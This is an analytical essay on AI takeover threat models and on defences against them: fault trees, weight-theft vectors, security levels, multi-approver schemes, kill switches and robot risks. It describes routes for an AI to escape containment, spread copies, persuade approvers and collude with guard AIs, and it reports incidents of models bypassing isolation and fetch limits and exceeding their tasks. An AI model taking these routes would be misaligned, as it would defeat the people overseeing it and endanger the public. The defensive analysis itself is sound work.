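A defender that spends money blocking a supposedly required stage wastes it if the AI can skip that stage, so the defender should check why anyone thinks the stage is required. Several researchers have published lists of what an AI would need to take over. An item on such a list is useful to a defender if every takeover plan depends on it, the AI has few enough ways to get it that all of them could be blocked, and somebody is able to block them.

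*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires all of its conditions (an AND gate) and disjunctive if any one of them is enough (an OR gate). Published models of takeover include both kinds.

### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, gives the most explicit list of requirements, in a fault tree called ASI-PATH. In its scenario, people build a seed AI, which improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. The tree joins six conditions with AND gates, so removing any one would prevent the catastrophe.

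| Condition | Interventions in the model that act on it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | None |
| People create a seed AI | Review boards for risky projects |
| Containment fails | Review boards, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, using AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
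| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

Defenders can act on only three of the six. They can't change whether self-improvement could produce a superintelligence. Nor can they change whether a very intelligent mind would become cooperative by itself, which researchers dispute. Deterrence looks more like something a defender could work on, but Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage.

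The root of this tree is a catastrophe, not a takeover. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. The first three conditions in the table are therefore enough for a takeover, and the other three determine whether it is catastrophic. In this model, a defender can prevent the takeover itself in two ways, by preventing the creation of a seed AI or by containing it.

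The tree has seven routes through the stage of creating a seed AI, including an AI modelled partly on the brain, a program that is good at AI research and little else, and a full emulation of a human brain. Emulation needs three steps (scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model), so blocking any one of them would close that route. But three of the seven routes are catch-alls for designs that nobody has listed, and a defender cannot block those designs one at a time.

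A review board could in principle stop any project, whether or not it was on the list. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards might work better on brain-inspired AI, which could need large dedicated projects, than on an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. They also point out that one country's board may have no authority over projects in other countries, and that any board could miss a secret project.

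The six conditions are required for this particular scenario. The first two concern only AIs that become superintelligent through self-improvement, so they would not apply to an AI that took over without improving itself.

### Gates that could be AND or OR

The containment condition covers both takeoff limits, which stop an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence, and superintelligence containment, which stops a finished superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits fail "or" superintelligence containment fails, but then restate this as the AI taking off "and" the resulting superintelligence not being contained.

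To see why that word matters, suppose the limits fail 50% of the time and superintelligence containment independently fails 20% of the time.

| Defender's action | Containment fails if both parts must fail (AND) | Containment fails if either part fails (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 60% |
| Halve the failure rate of takeoff limits | 5% | 40% |
| Halve the failure rate of superintelligence containment | 5% | 55% |

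With an AND gate, the defender should improve whichever part is cheaper to improve. With an OR gate, the defender should start with the weaker part, and will eventually have to pay to improve both.

The AND gate fits the rest of the model better. Barrett and Baum define containment as anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, and either part would do that if it worked. If so, superintelligence containment looks much narrower than takeoff limits, with two routes through it against six. An AI gets past containment if the developers never install any or if the AI escapes. But "escape" covers persuading the guards, using channels that the designers overlooked and pretending to malfunction, so the real width is greater. And if an AI could take over before it was superintelligent, takeoff limits might not stop it.

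Barrett and Baum mark two other gates "AND/OR?" because they do not know which is right. Both concern human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. The upper gate joins measures built into the seed AI with measures taken during self-improvement. The lower gate joins four kinds of built-in measure: goals that will be safe in the finished superintelligence, goals that stay stable, openness to training during self-improvement, and any other measure. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result for every combination of AND and OR, perhaps with a probability for each.

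The table does this for five measures that each fail 20% of the time, independently. It counts everything done during self-improvement as one measure.

| Upper gate | Lower gate | What has to work | Chance of unsafe goals | If one built-in measure were perfect | If the measure during self-improvement were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | Any one of the five | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| AND | OR | All four built-in measures, or the one during self-improvement | 11.8% | 9.8% | 0% |
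| OR | AND | The one during self-improvement and any built-in measure | 20.1% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| OR | OR | All five | 67.2% | 59.0% | 59.0% |

The same five measures could make the AI's goals almost certainly safe or probably unsafe, depending on two gates that nobody has settled. If every measure costs the same to perfect, perfecting the one taken during self-improvement is at least as good as perfecting any other, whichever gates are right. If the four rows are equally likely, it would lower the average risk from 24.8% to 14.8%, while perfecting one built-in measure would lower it only to 22.2%.

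This advice fails if the AI improves itself too quickly for people to step in. The safety of its goals would then depend entirely on what the developers had built in beforehand.

### What extinction needs and takeover doesn't

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes how a team he led at RAND examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change to kill every human being. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Releasing a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

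The team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of them. This is a clear claim that four stages are required for extinction, but takeover is an easier goal, and an AI could pursue it first.

| Needed for extinction | Needed for takeover? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, many other objectives would lead to it |
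| Control over the physical systems that create the threat | In some form, though perhaps through people who run such systems |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough | Not always, since it might use threats or act too fast for people to respond |
| The ability to carry on without people | Not at first, since people could keep the power stations running |

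Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The Netherlands had about 9 million inhabitants in May 1940, when its army surrendered after German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam and threatened other cities. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to build the robots and factories it would need to do without people.

Even for extinction, the first requirement is open to doubt. An AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Barrett and Baum take an example from the researcher Steve Omohundro, in which an AI hoards the world's resources to play better chess.

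The choice of goal matters most for a budget at the fourth requirement. Strict limits on robots might prevent an AI from surviving without people, and so prevent extinction, but they wouldn't stop it from taking over a world in which people still did the maintenance. They might still be worth paying for, because an AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures all act on the second requirement, and would also remove some of the threats an AI could use to make governments obey.

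### Five kinds of infrastructure

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five dependencies that authorities could cut off once an AI was already operating outside human control: data centres, communication networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. According to the paper, the AI would need all five to function across the world, but only some of them to survive in one place or region.

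So the same list needs two different gates:

worldwide operation = data centres and networks and robots and factories and electricity

survival somewhere = one local refuge or another local refuge or another

A refuge might be a data centre with its own generator. Cutting any one of the five dependencies everywhere would end the AI's worldwide operation, but a defender who wanted to destroy the AI completely would have to close every refuge.

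An AI that survives in a refuge can also return to worldwide operation. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) among many people's home devices before the authorities act. A small program on those devices monitors the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions are lifted. Blocking one required stage would stop such an AI only while the block lasted, and keeping networks or power off for long would itself be a disaster.

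Gruetzemacher lists the dependencies roughly in order of how much damage shutting them down would do, from least to most. If all five dependencies are required, a defender should start at the data-centre end of the list, since cutting electricity could endanger billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. But a sophisticated AI might have moved from data centres to consumer devices that the authorities couldn't easily reach. In that case, either the data-centre stage would include more than data centres, or the AI would skip it.

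A takeover probably does not require the AI to have its own robots and factories either. Gruetzemacher describes "slow capture", in which society depends more and more on AI over several years while people lose the skills and institutions they would need to supervise it. Human workers would keep running the factories and repairing the data centres, so removing the robots would make little difference. The defender could still take physical measures, such as switching off the power, but people might be unable to agree to do so.

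### Motive, power and resistance

Other frameworks list conditions that concern the AI itself. One by Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), as summarized by Gruetzemacher, has three conditions for loss of control. Roughly, the AI has goals that people did not intend (misalignment), resists correction (incorrigibility) and has enough power to matter (empowerment). *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses three similar factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring. It divides these into 13 aspects that researchers can measure separately.

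If an AI needed all three, a developer could prevent a takeover by removing whichever was easiest to remove. Removing the motive would mean removing all five forms of it that the behavioural framework lists: curiosity beyond what the AI is authorized to explore, self-preservation, seeking power, favouring AIs over people, and seeking approval at the expense of truth.

A takeover might not require a misaligned motive, though. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some owners may want their AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would run society better. An AI could then take over by obeying its owner. Slow capture would not require anyone to intend a takeover.

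Evading monitoring is also a doubtful requirement, since people might see the attempt and fail to stop it in time. Power is a much more plausible requirement, because an AI with no access to people, money, machines or weapons could not take over, whatever its goals. But power comes in so many forms that this stage may be the widest, and developers have commercial reasons to keep giving AIs more of it.

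### The case for many separate routes

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) makes the fullest case for the opposing view, that a takeover has no single bottleneck worth defending. Sotala argues that things could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. These ways differ in how an AI becomes dangerously capable, how it gets the freedom to act, when it turns against people, and whether there is one such AI or several.

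Some routes to takeover seem not to require an AI to escape confinement, which has been proposed as a necessary stage. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala describes four routes to a decisive advantage. In one of them, AIs gradually make up more of the economy and people have ever stronger reasons to hand over control, so no AI has to escape. Limiting sudden self-improvement would leave a gradual takeover possible, and vice versa. The routes can also combine, because an AI that had slowly accumulated power might then find a way to make itself far more capable.

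Sotala also questions whether a decisive advantage is the right thing to guard against. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) introduces the idea of a "major strategic advantage", enough to threaten human society with catastrophe but not necessarily to rule the world. An AI that acted too early might fail to take over but still kill hundreds of millions of people. Another might rebel only to gain more independence, or to defend itself against more powerful AIs. A defender who had spent the whole budget on blocking the last stage before world domination would not stop either of them.

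This is a strong argument against relying on that last stage and against any model with only one kind of takeover, but a weaker argument that no stage is required. Sotala treats the routes to dangerous capability separately from the routes to autonomy, and an AI would seem to need both. If so, the tree has an AND gate with wide OR gates below it, like the example tree of three stages. The variety of routes then increases the budget needed to close a stage, but the stage is still required.

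### The single domain theorem

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* puts the pessimistic view more sharply with its "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in just one domain and winning there is sufficient for takeover. The domains might include hacking, manipulating people or creating new technology. The post rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker, computer security as moderately favouring the attacker, and most other areas as unclear, but it describes these ratings as speculative.

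The theorem's logic is hard to fault because it follows from the meaning of "sufficient". If hacking alone could achieve a takeover, a perfect defence against engineered diseases would not prevent one. But the claim that some domain is sufficient on its own needs evidence.

The post's own example does not settle this. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. This plan spans more than one domain, because it takes both persuasion and control of a weapon. It is also a chain of steps, and stopping any one of them would stop the plan. The post itself says that defences would need to interrupt the sequence.

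Now add a second plan, in which the AI escapes, gets a laboratory to make a dangerous pathogen, releases it and makes the same threat. The two plans are alternatives, but they share a step:

takeover = escape and threat and ((weapon and firing) or (pathogen and release))

Preventing escape stops both plans, whereas a defender who guards each domain separately has to protect both the weapons and the laboratories. The theorem therefore allows a stage to be required, as long as the plans in all the sufficient domains pass through it.

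The post describes two kinds of takeover. In a "blitz", an AI attacks during or soon after its development, perhaps after escaping. In the slower kind, companies and governments deploy the AI widely, and it gathers power from the positions they have given it. The slower kind needs no escape, so escape is not a required stage.

Blocking a stage that most takeover plans share, such as escape, can be worth the money even if one plan avoids it, provided that the defender also blocks that plan. Suppose that protecting the weapons costs 5 units, protecting the laboratories costs 7 and preventing escape costs 9, and that the AI could also take over through politics without escaping, which costs 4 to block. Guarding the weapons, the laboratories and the political route separately would cost 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 units, while preventing escape and blocking the political route would cost 9 + 4 = 13.

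A takeover that breaks no laws may be the hardest kind to block. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that AIs working for the defence would have to obey the law, and that people could not legally stop an AI that took over without breaking it. An AI that gained influence only through contracts, advice and persuasion might give the police no grounds to intervene. New laws could change this, but they would have to pass before the AI had much influence over legislators.

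The theorem also implies that biosecurity, computer security and protection against propaganda don't work as three layers against an attacker who needs only one of these domains, because that attacker meets only one of the defences. Checks on an AI before its release and monitoring afterwards apply earlier in most takeover plans, so they can protect several domains at once. In a fictional example in the post, a logistics AI passes its safety checks and starts hiding copies of itself in other systems. Monitoring then detects its unusual network traffic and use of computing power, and people isolate it before it chooses a final method of attack.

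### Requirements that are harder to skip

The more broadly a stage is defined, the more likely it is to be required, but the more it usually costs to block. For example, an AI must certainly take some action before it can take over, but knowing this doesn't help a defender. The table starts with claims that would give a defender something specific to do and ends with a stage that an AI would find much harder to avoid.

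| Claimed requirement | How an AI might avoid it |
|---|---|
| Copy itself out of its developer's computers | Work from inside the company |
| Acquire more computing power | Use the computers it already runs on |
| Hide from people | Act too fast, or become too useful to switch off |
| Keep running until people can no longer take back control | Hard to see how |

The last requirement follows almost directly from the definition of a takeover. An AI that people had shut down everywhere might already have caused a catastrophe, but it would not control anything. A successor it had designed would count as another AI, which would also have to keep running.

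People can also act on this stage, because computers need electricity and are usually in buildings that somebody owns. But the AI might be running on its developer's machines, in rented or stolen data centres, or on home computers, and closing this stage requires being able to find and stop every copy in time. People must also be willing to stop the AI, which could be difficult if hospitals, banks and the people giving the order had all come to depend on it.

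## What hardening a required stage involves

Stopping every copy of an AI is far easier while they are all in one company's data centres. A defender might therefore concentrate on keeping a model's weights inside the developer, although this wouldn't stop an AI that could take over from there. Security experts have listed the ways weights could get out, so this stage is a good test of the advice to concentrate defences on one stage.

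### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 security and AI experts and listed 38 "attack vectors", methods that could help a thief steal a model's weights. People have already used the vast majority of these methods in real attacks on other systems.

| Category | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about |
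| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in it |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating the model by training another on its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Getting into a network with no internet connection |
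| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND warns that methods from different categories can often act as independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for gaps in another. This stage therefore contains a wide OR gate, meaning the attacker needs only one of many routes to succeed. In the exponential model, reducing the attacker's chance to 5% takes 3 units of money per route, which comes to 6 units for a stage with two routes and 114 for a stage with 38.

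The true width is uncertain. Some of the 38 methods are only steps in a longer attack, so a thief might need to combine several, which gives the defender more places to stop it. But RAND also assumes that there are methods security experts don't yet know about.

An AI trying to copy itself out differs from the human thieves RAND considered. It could hardly arrange an armed break-in, but it might already be running on the computers that hold its weights. That makes it more like a disloyal employee, a threat that RAND's experts generally agreed was serious.

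### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added measure | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers | Not specified |
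| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in production use | 8 |

In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

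There is little public evidence of which security level each developer has reached in 2026, but one incident suggests that OpenAI was well short of SL5. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models ran with reduced safeguards so testers could see their full hacking abilities, and the incident doesn't show that they could have copied out their own weights.

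### Making a wide stage narrower

A defender doesn't have to guard all 38 routes separately if many of them pass through the same place. RAND describes the main theme of SL3 as shrinking the "attack surface", which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

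One shared obstacle is the size of the weights, which take up terabytes. Suppose a model has 2 terabytes of weights and hardware lets only 1 megabyte leave the building each second. Copying the weights out would take 23 days, even if the thief could use the whole connection. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take more than six years. The limit slows the thief equally whether they use a stolen password or an unknown software flaw, so it protects against methods nobody has listed.

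RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. How well a limit works, and how much it disrupts, may depend on how much data the model has to send. If a popular service sent its customers 400 gigabytes of text a day, a limit that allowed this traffic would also let 2 terabytes of weights out in five days. A model that only a few researchers used could have a much lower limit.

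A limit on outgoing data also can't stop a thief who finds a copy of the weights elsewhere or carries a disk out of the building, so RAND recommends keeping the weights in as few places as possible. Experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access them, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen.

### Removing internet access

Several organizations took a similar approach in autumn 2026, restricting or removing their models' internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

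Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude had been doing on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link shorteners to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

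The link-shortening case shows why guarding every route is hard. A developer can add a rule against link shorteners, but the AI may find another way past the limits. Suppose there are ten such routes, each guarded by a filter with an independent 5% chance of failing, and the AI can try them all. The AI has about a 40% chance of finding at least one open. If the developer disconnects the network instead, and the disconnection has a 5% chance of failing, the AI's chance is 5%.

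Disconnecting the network affects more than one stage. In the example tree, an AI without internet access would find it harder to copy itself out (A1), buy computing power (B1) or manipulate politics (C2). But these protections would fail together if somebody left a connection open. OpenAI continually tests the containment with its strongest models, which should help find such mistakes. However, a model that wanted to escape might not report every weakness it found.

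The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) kept some internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given AI agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers would have it. Some of the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September.

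AISI allows internet access during tests because a test without it may underestimate what an AI could do online. A developer that keeps a model offline during training will usually connect it later, since customers want AI systems that can browse the web and send emails. The offline period therefore doesn't block this stage permanently, but it gives the developer time to find dangerous behaviour.

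### Limits that apply even to a superintelligence

All these measures might fail against an AI much cleverer than the people who designed them. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize a RAND report that suggests building defences on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. These limits come from the difficulty of some computations, from information theory and from the physical world. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this approach as a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

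Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. Alice and Bob add defences as they assume that AIvan is more and more capable:

- They take their encryption keys offline, in case AIvan can find stored keys.
- They use Faraday shielding, which blocks radio signals from their equipment.
- They switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.
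- They finally use a one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message.

Ordinary encryption relies on the difficulty of a computation. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried 10^30 keys a second would need more than 10^39 years on average to find the right one. But nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and a superintelligence might find one.

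A one-time pad doesn't have this weakness. Suppose AIvan intercepts the letters CULB, and each letter of the key shows how far Alice moved the matching letter of her message along the alphabet (A means no move, B means one place, and so on). The message is STOP if the key is KBXM, but WAIT if the key is GUDI. Every four-letter message fits some key, and all keys are equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing from the intercepted letters about which message Alice sent.

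The proof doesn't cover what happens before Alice encrypts the message or after Bob reads it. AIvan could look at Bob's screen, steal the key or persuade Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that the defences might not hold forever, but they argue that each one forces the AI to use time, computing power or energy and makes people more likely to notice the attack.

### Several approvers in series

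Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI could get around technical defences by persuading people, but that this is unreliable because persuasion can fail and the target may report the attempt. They suggest requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, so that an AI would have to persuade all of them.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one approver. The first column of results below assumes the approvers decide independently. The other two use the beta-factor model, in which some failures affect all the approvers at once.

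| Approvers who must all agree | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Approvers might fail together because they all trust the same faked evidence or work for the same impatient manager. Choosing approvers from different organizations who check the facts through separate channels would make this less likely.

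The rule for combining approvals also matters. Vermeer and Heitzenrater mention shared-secret schemes, which split a key among several people. A company might let any three of five people rebuild the key, so that work can continue when two are on holiday. But this gives the AI ten different trios it could persuade. If it can approach all five people and they decide independently, its chance of persuading at least three is 5.8%, about seven times its chance of persuading all three approvers in a fixed group.

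An AI may also be able to try more than once. With three independent approvers, 100 separate attempts would give it a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of being reported, and a report led people to shut the AI down, its chance of ever succeeding would be at most 1.6%, however many attempts it planned. Getting people to report strange requests may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another approver.

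### How much there is to harden

Even human attackers have beaten many of the safeguards in the RAND proposal. The Stuxnet computer worm reached equipment in Iran's nuclear programme that had no internet connection. An employee can carry a device out of a shielded room, and good encryption doesn't protect data if someone gives away the key. Describing a defence as "offline" or "encrypted" is therefore not enough, although these cases don't show that several such defences would fail together.

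A more serious difficulty is the number of things that would need protection. Alice and Bob have one message to protect, whereas a country has power stations, water supplies, laboratories, weapons and millions of connected vehicles. An AI might need to attack only a few of these successfully to frighten a government into obeying it. It might also invent a weapon that no existing defence addresses. Requiring several approvers for every dangerous machine would be slow and expensive, and many owners would see no reason to pay.

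Time may also be short. RAND expected some of the measures for its highest level to take years. OpenAI describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers benefit as much. It also lists problems that have lasted for decades, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It seems optimistic to expect people to fix these in a year or two, although AI can now do more of the work.

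Hardening the targets has a large advantage over containing an AI at its developer, because it would also protect against an AI that somebody had stolen, released openly or ordered to take over. A defender could therefore start with the few targets that would do the most harm if compromised, such as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, without waiting for a plan that covers everything.

### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

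Some pessimists about containment argue that people will need superintelligent AIs to guard against a superintelligent AI. If such an AI's plan is missing from the takeover tree, defenders could still try to recognize it as the AI carries it out. But if people can't recognize it themselves, they would need help from AIs with similar abilities.

AI guards would be a new danger, because they could take over by cooperating with the AI they were supposed to stop. Suppose the guards miss 1% of attacks when they are loyal, but have a 5% chance of siding with the attacker. The attacker's chance of getting past them is about 6%, and most of that comes from disloyalty, so making the guards better at spotting attacks would barely help. The defender should instead make it harder for the AIs to communicate secretly, or find checks that don't depend on the guards' loyalty.

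Something less capable than a superintelligence might still be able to stop one. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data can slow an AI down even if nobody understands its plan. Defences that leave some chance of takeover can still reduce how much depends on the AI's motives, because an AI with few options, each likely to fail, has more reason to cooperate than one with many easy options. This helps only if the AI has something to lose by attempting takeover or something to gain by cooperating.

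### Shutting everything down at the last moment

If containment fails, people might still try to stop the AI by switching off the systems it depends on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off. A developer can prepare to shut down the computers it controls, and OpenAI can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

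Time matters because an AI that spreads makes the stage wider. Suppose the authorities have a 99% chance of shutting down any one site in time, independently of the others. If the AI had copies at 100 sites, the authorities would shut down all of them in time only 37% of the time, and with 1,000 sites they would almost certainly miss at least one.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. He considered three ways to shut down the internet as one option.

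| Method | What the United States would need to control | Why the AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks | Nearly all of the largest network providers, most of them probably foreign | It might set up routes through smaller networks |
| Disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organizations that run its root servers, nine of them American | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
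| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Sites around the world, including more than 1,000 exchange points | It could use satellites, domestic networks and private links |

Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. But people might need the internet to coordinate their response, and they would still have to find and remove every copy of the AI.

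Vermeer also considered exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering just a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside, while the pulses could badly damage the power grid people rely on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

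Vermeer's third option was to release simpler AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. These programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably, which made prevention and planning far more important.

This finding covers only global measures taken late. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to one group of data centres, and thought they would probably be better whenever the authorities knew where to aim. But the authorities may not know this. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who or what was responsible. Spending money on tracking where powerful models run could therefore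 make a shutdown much more useful.

### Robots and the stage of physical action

An AI with no machines of its own can still act in the physical world by persuading, paying or threatening people, but robots would give it more ways to act. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, which they define broadly to include drones and self-driving cars, could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. The danger would be greatest from robots that can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and run powerful AI on their onboard computers.

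In one imagined attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, robots, drones and self-driving vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping.

The example tree shows how one new route can change a defender's plans. Suppose hijacking robots becomes a fifth route through stage C, costing the AI 5 units to use and the defender 7 to block. Closing stage C would then cost 22 units instead of 15. If the defender had spent 7 units blocking A3, C1 and C2, the cheapest attack would now cost 17 instead of 24. Blocking A2 and A3 for 5 units would be better, because it would leave the cheapest attack at 20. Closing stage A would still cost 9 units and stop every attack in the tree.

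The number of robots is a poor measure of how many routes an AI would have. If a million robots accept updates from one company, an AI that breaks into the update system may be able to control them all. A defender could protect that one system instead of each robot, for example by requiring several people to approve every update. But a mistake there would affect all million robots, so it would also help to build some safety limits into the hardware, where an update couldn't change them.

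Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialized robots over general-purpose ones, requiring set levels of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can only clean floors is far less useful to an attacker than one that can drive, climb stairs and use tools. But general-purpose robots may be the most profitable, and Vermeer and colleagues found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that a country could adopt without risking its competitiveness. They want governments to start building the necessary institutions now, because it will probably be too late once the robots are in use.
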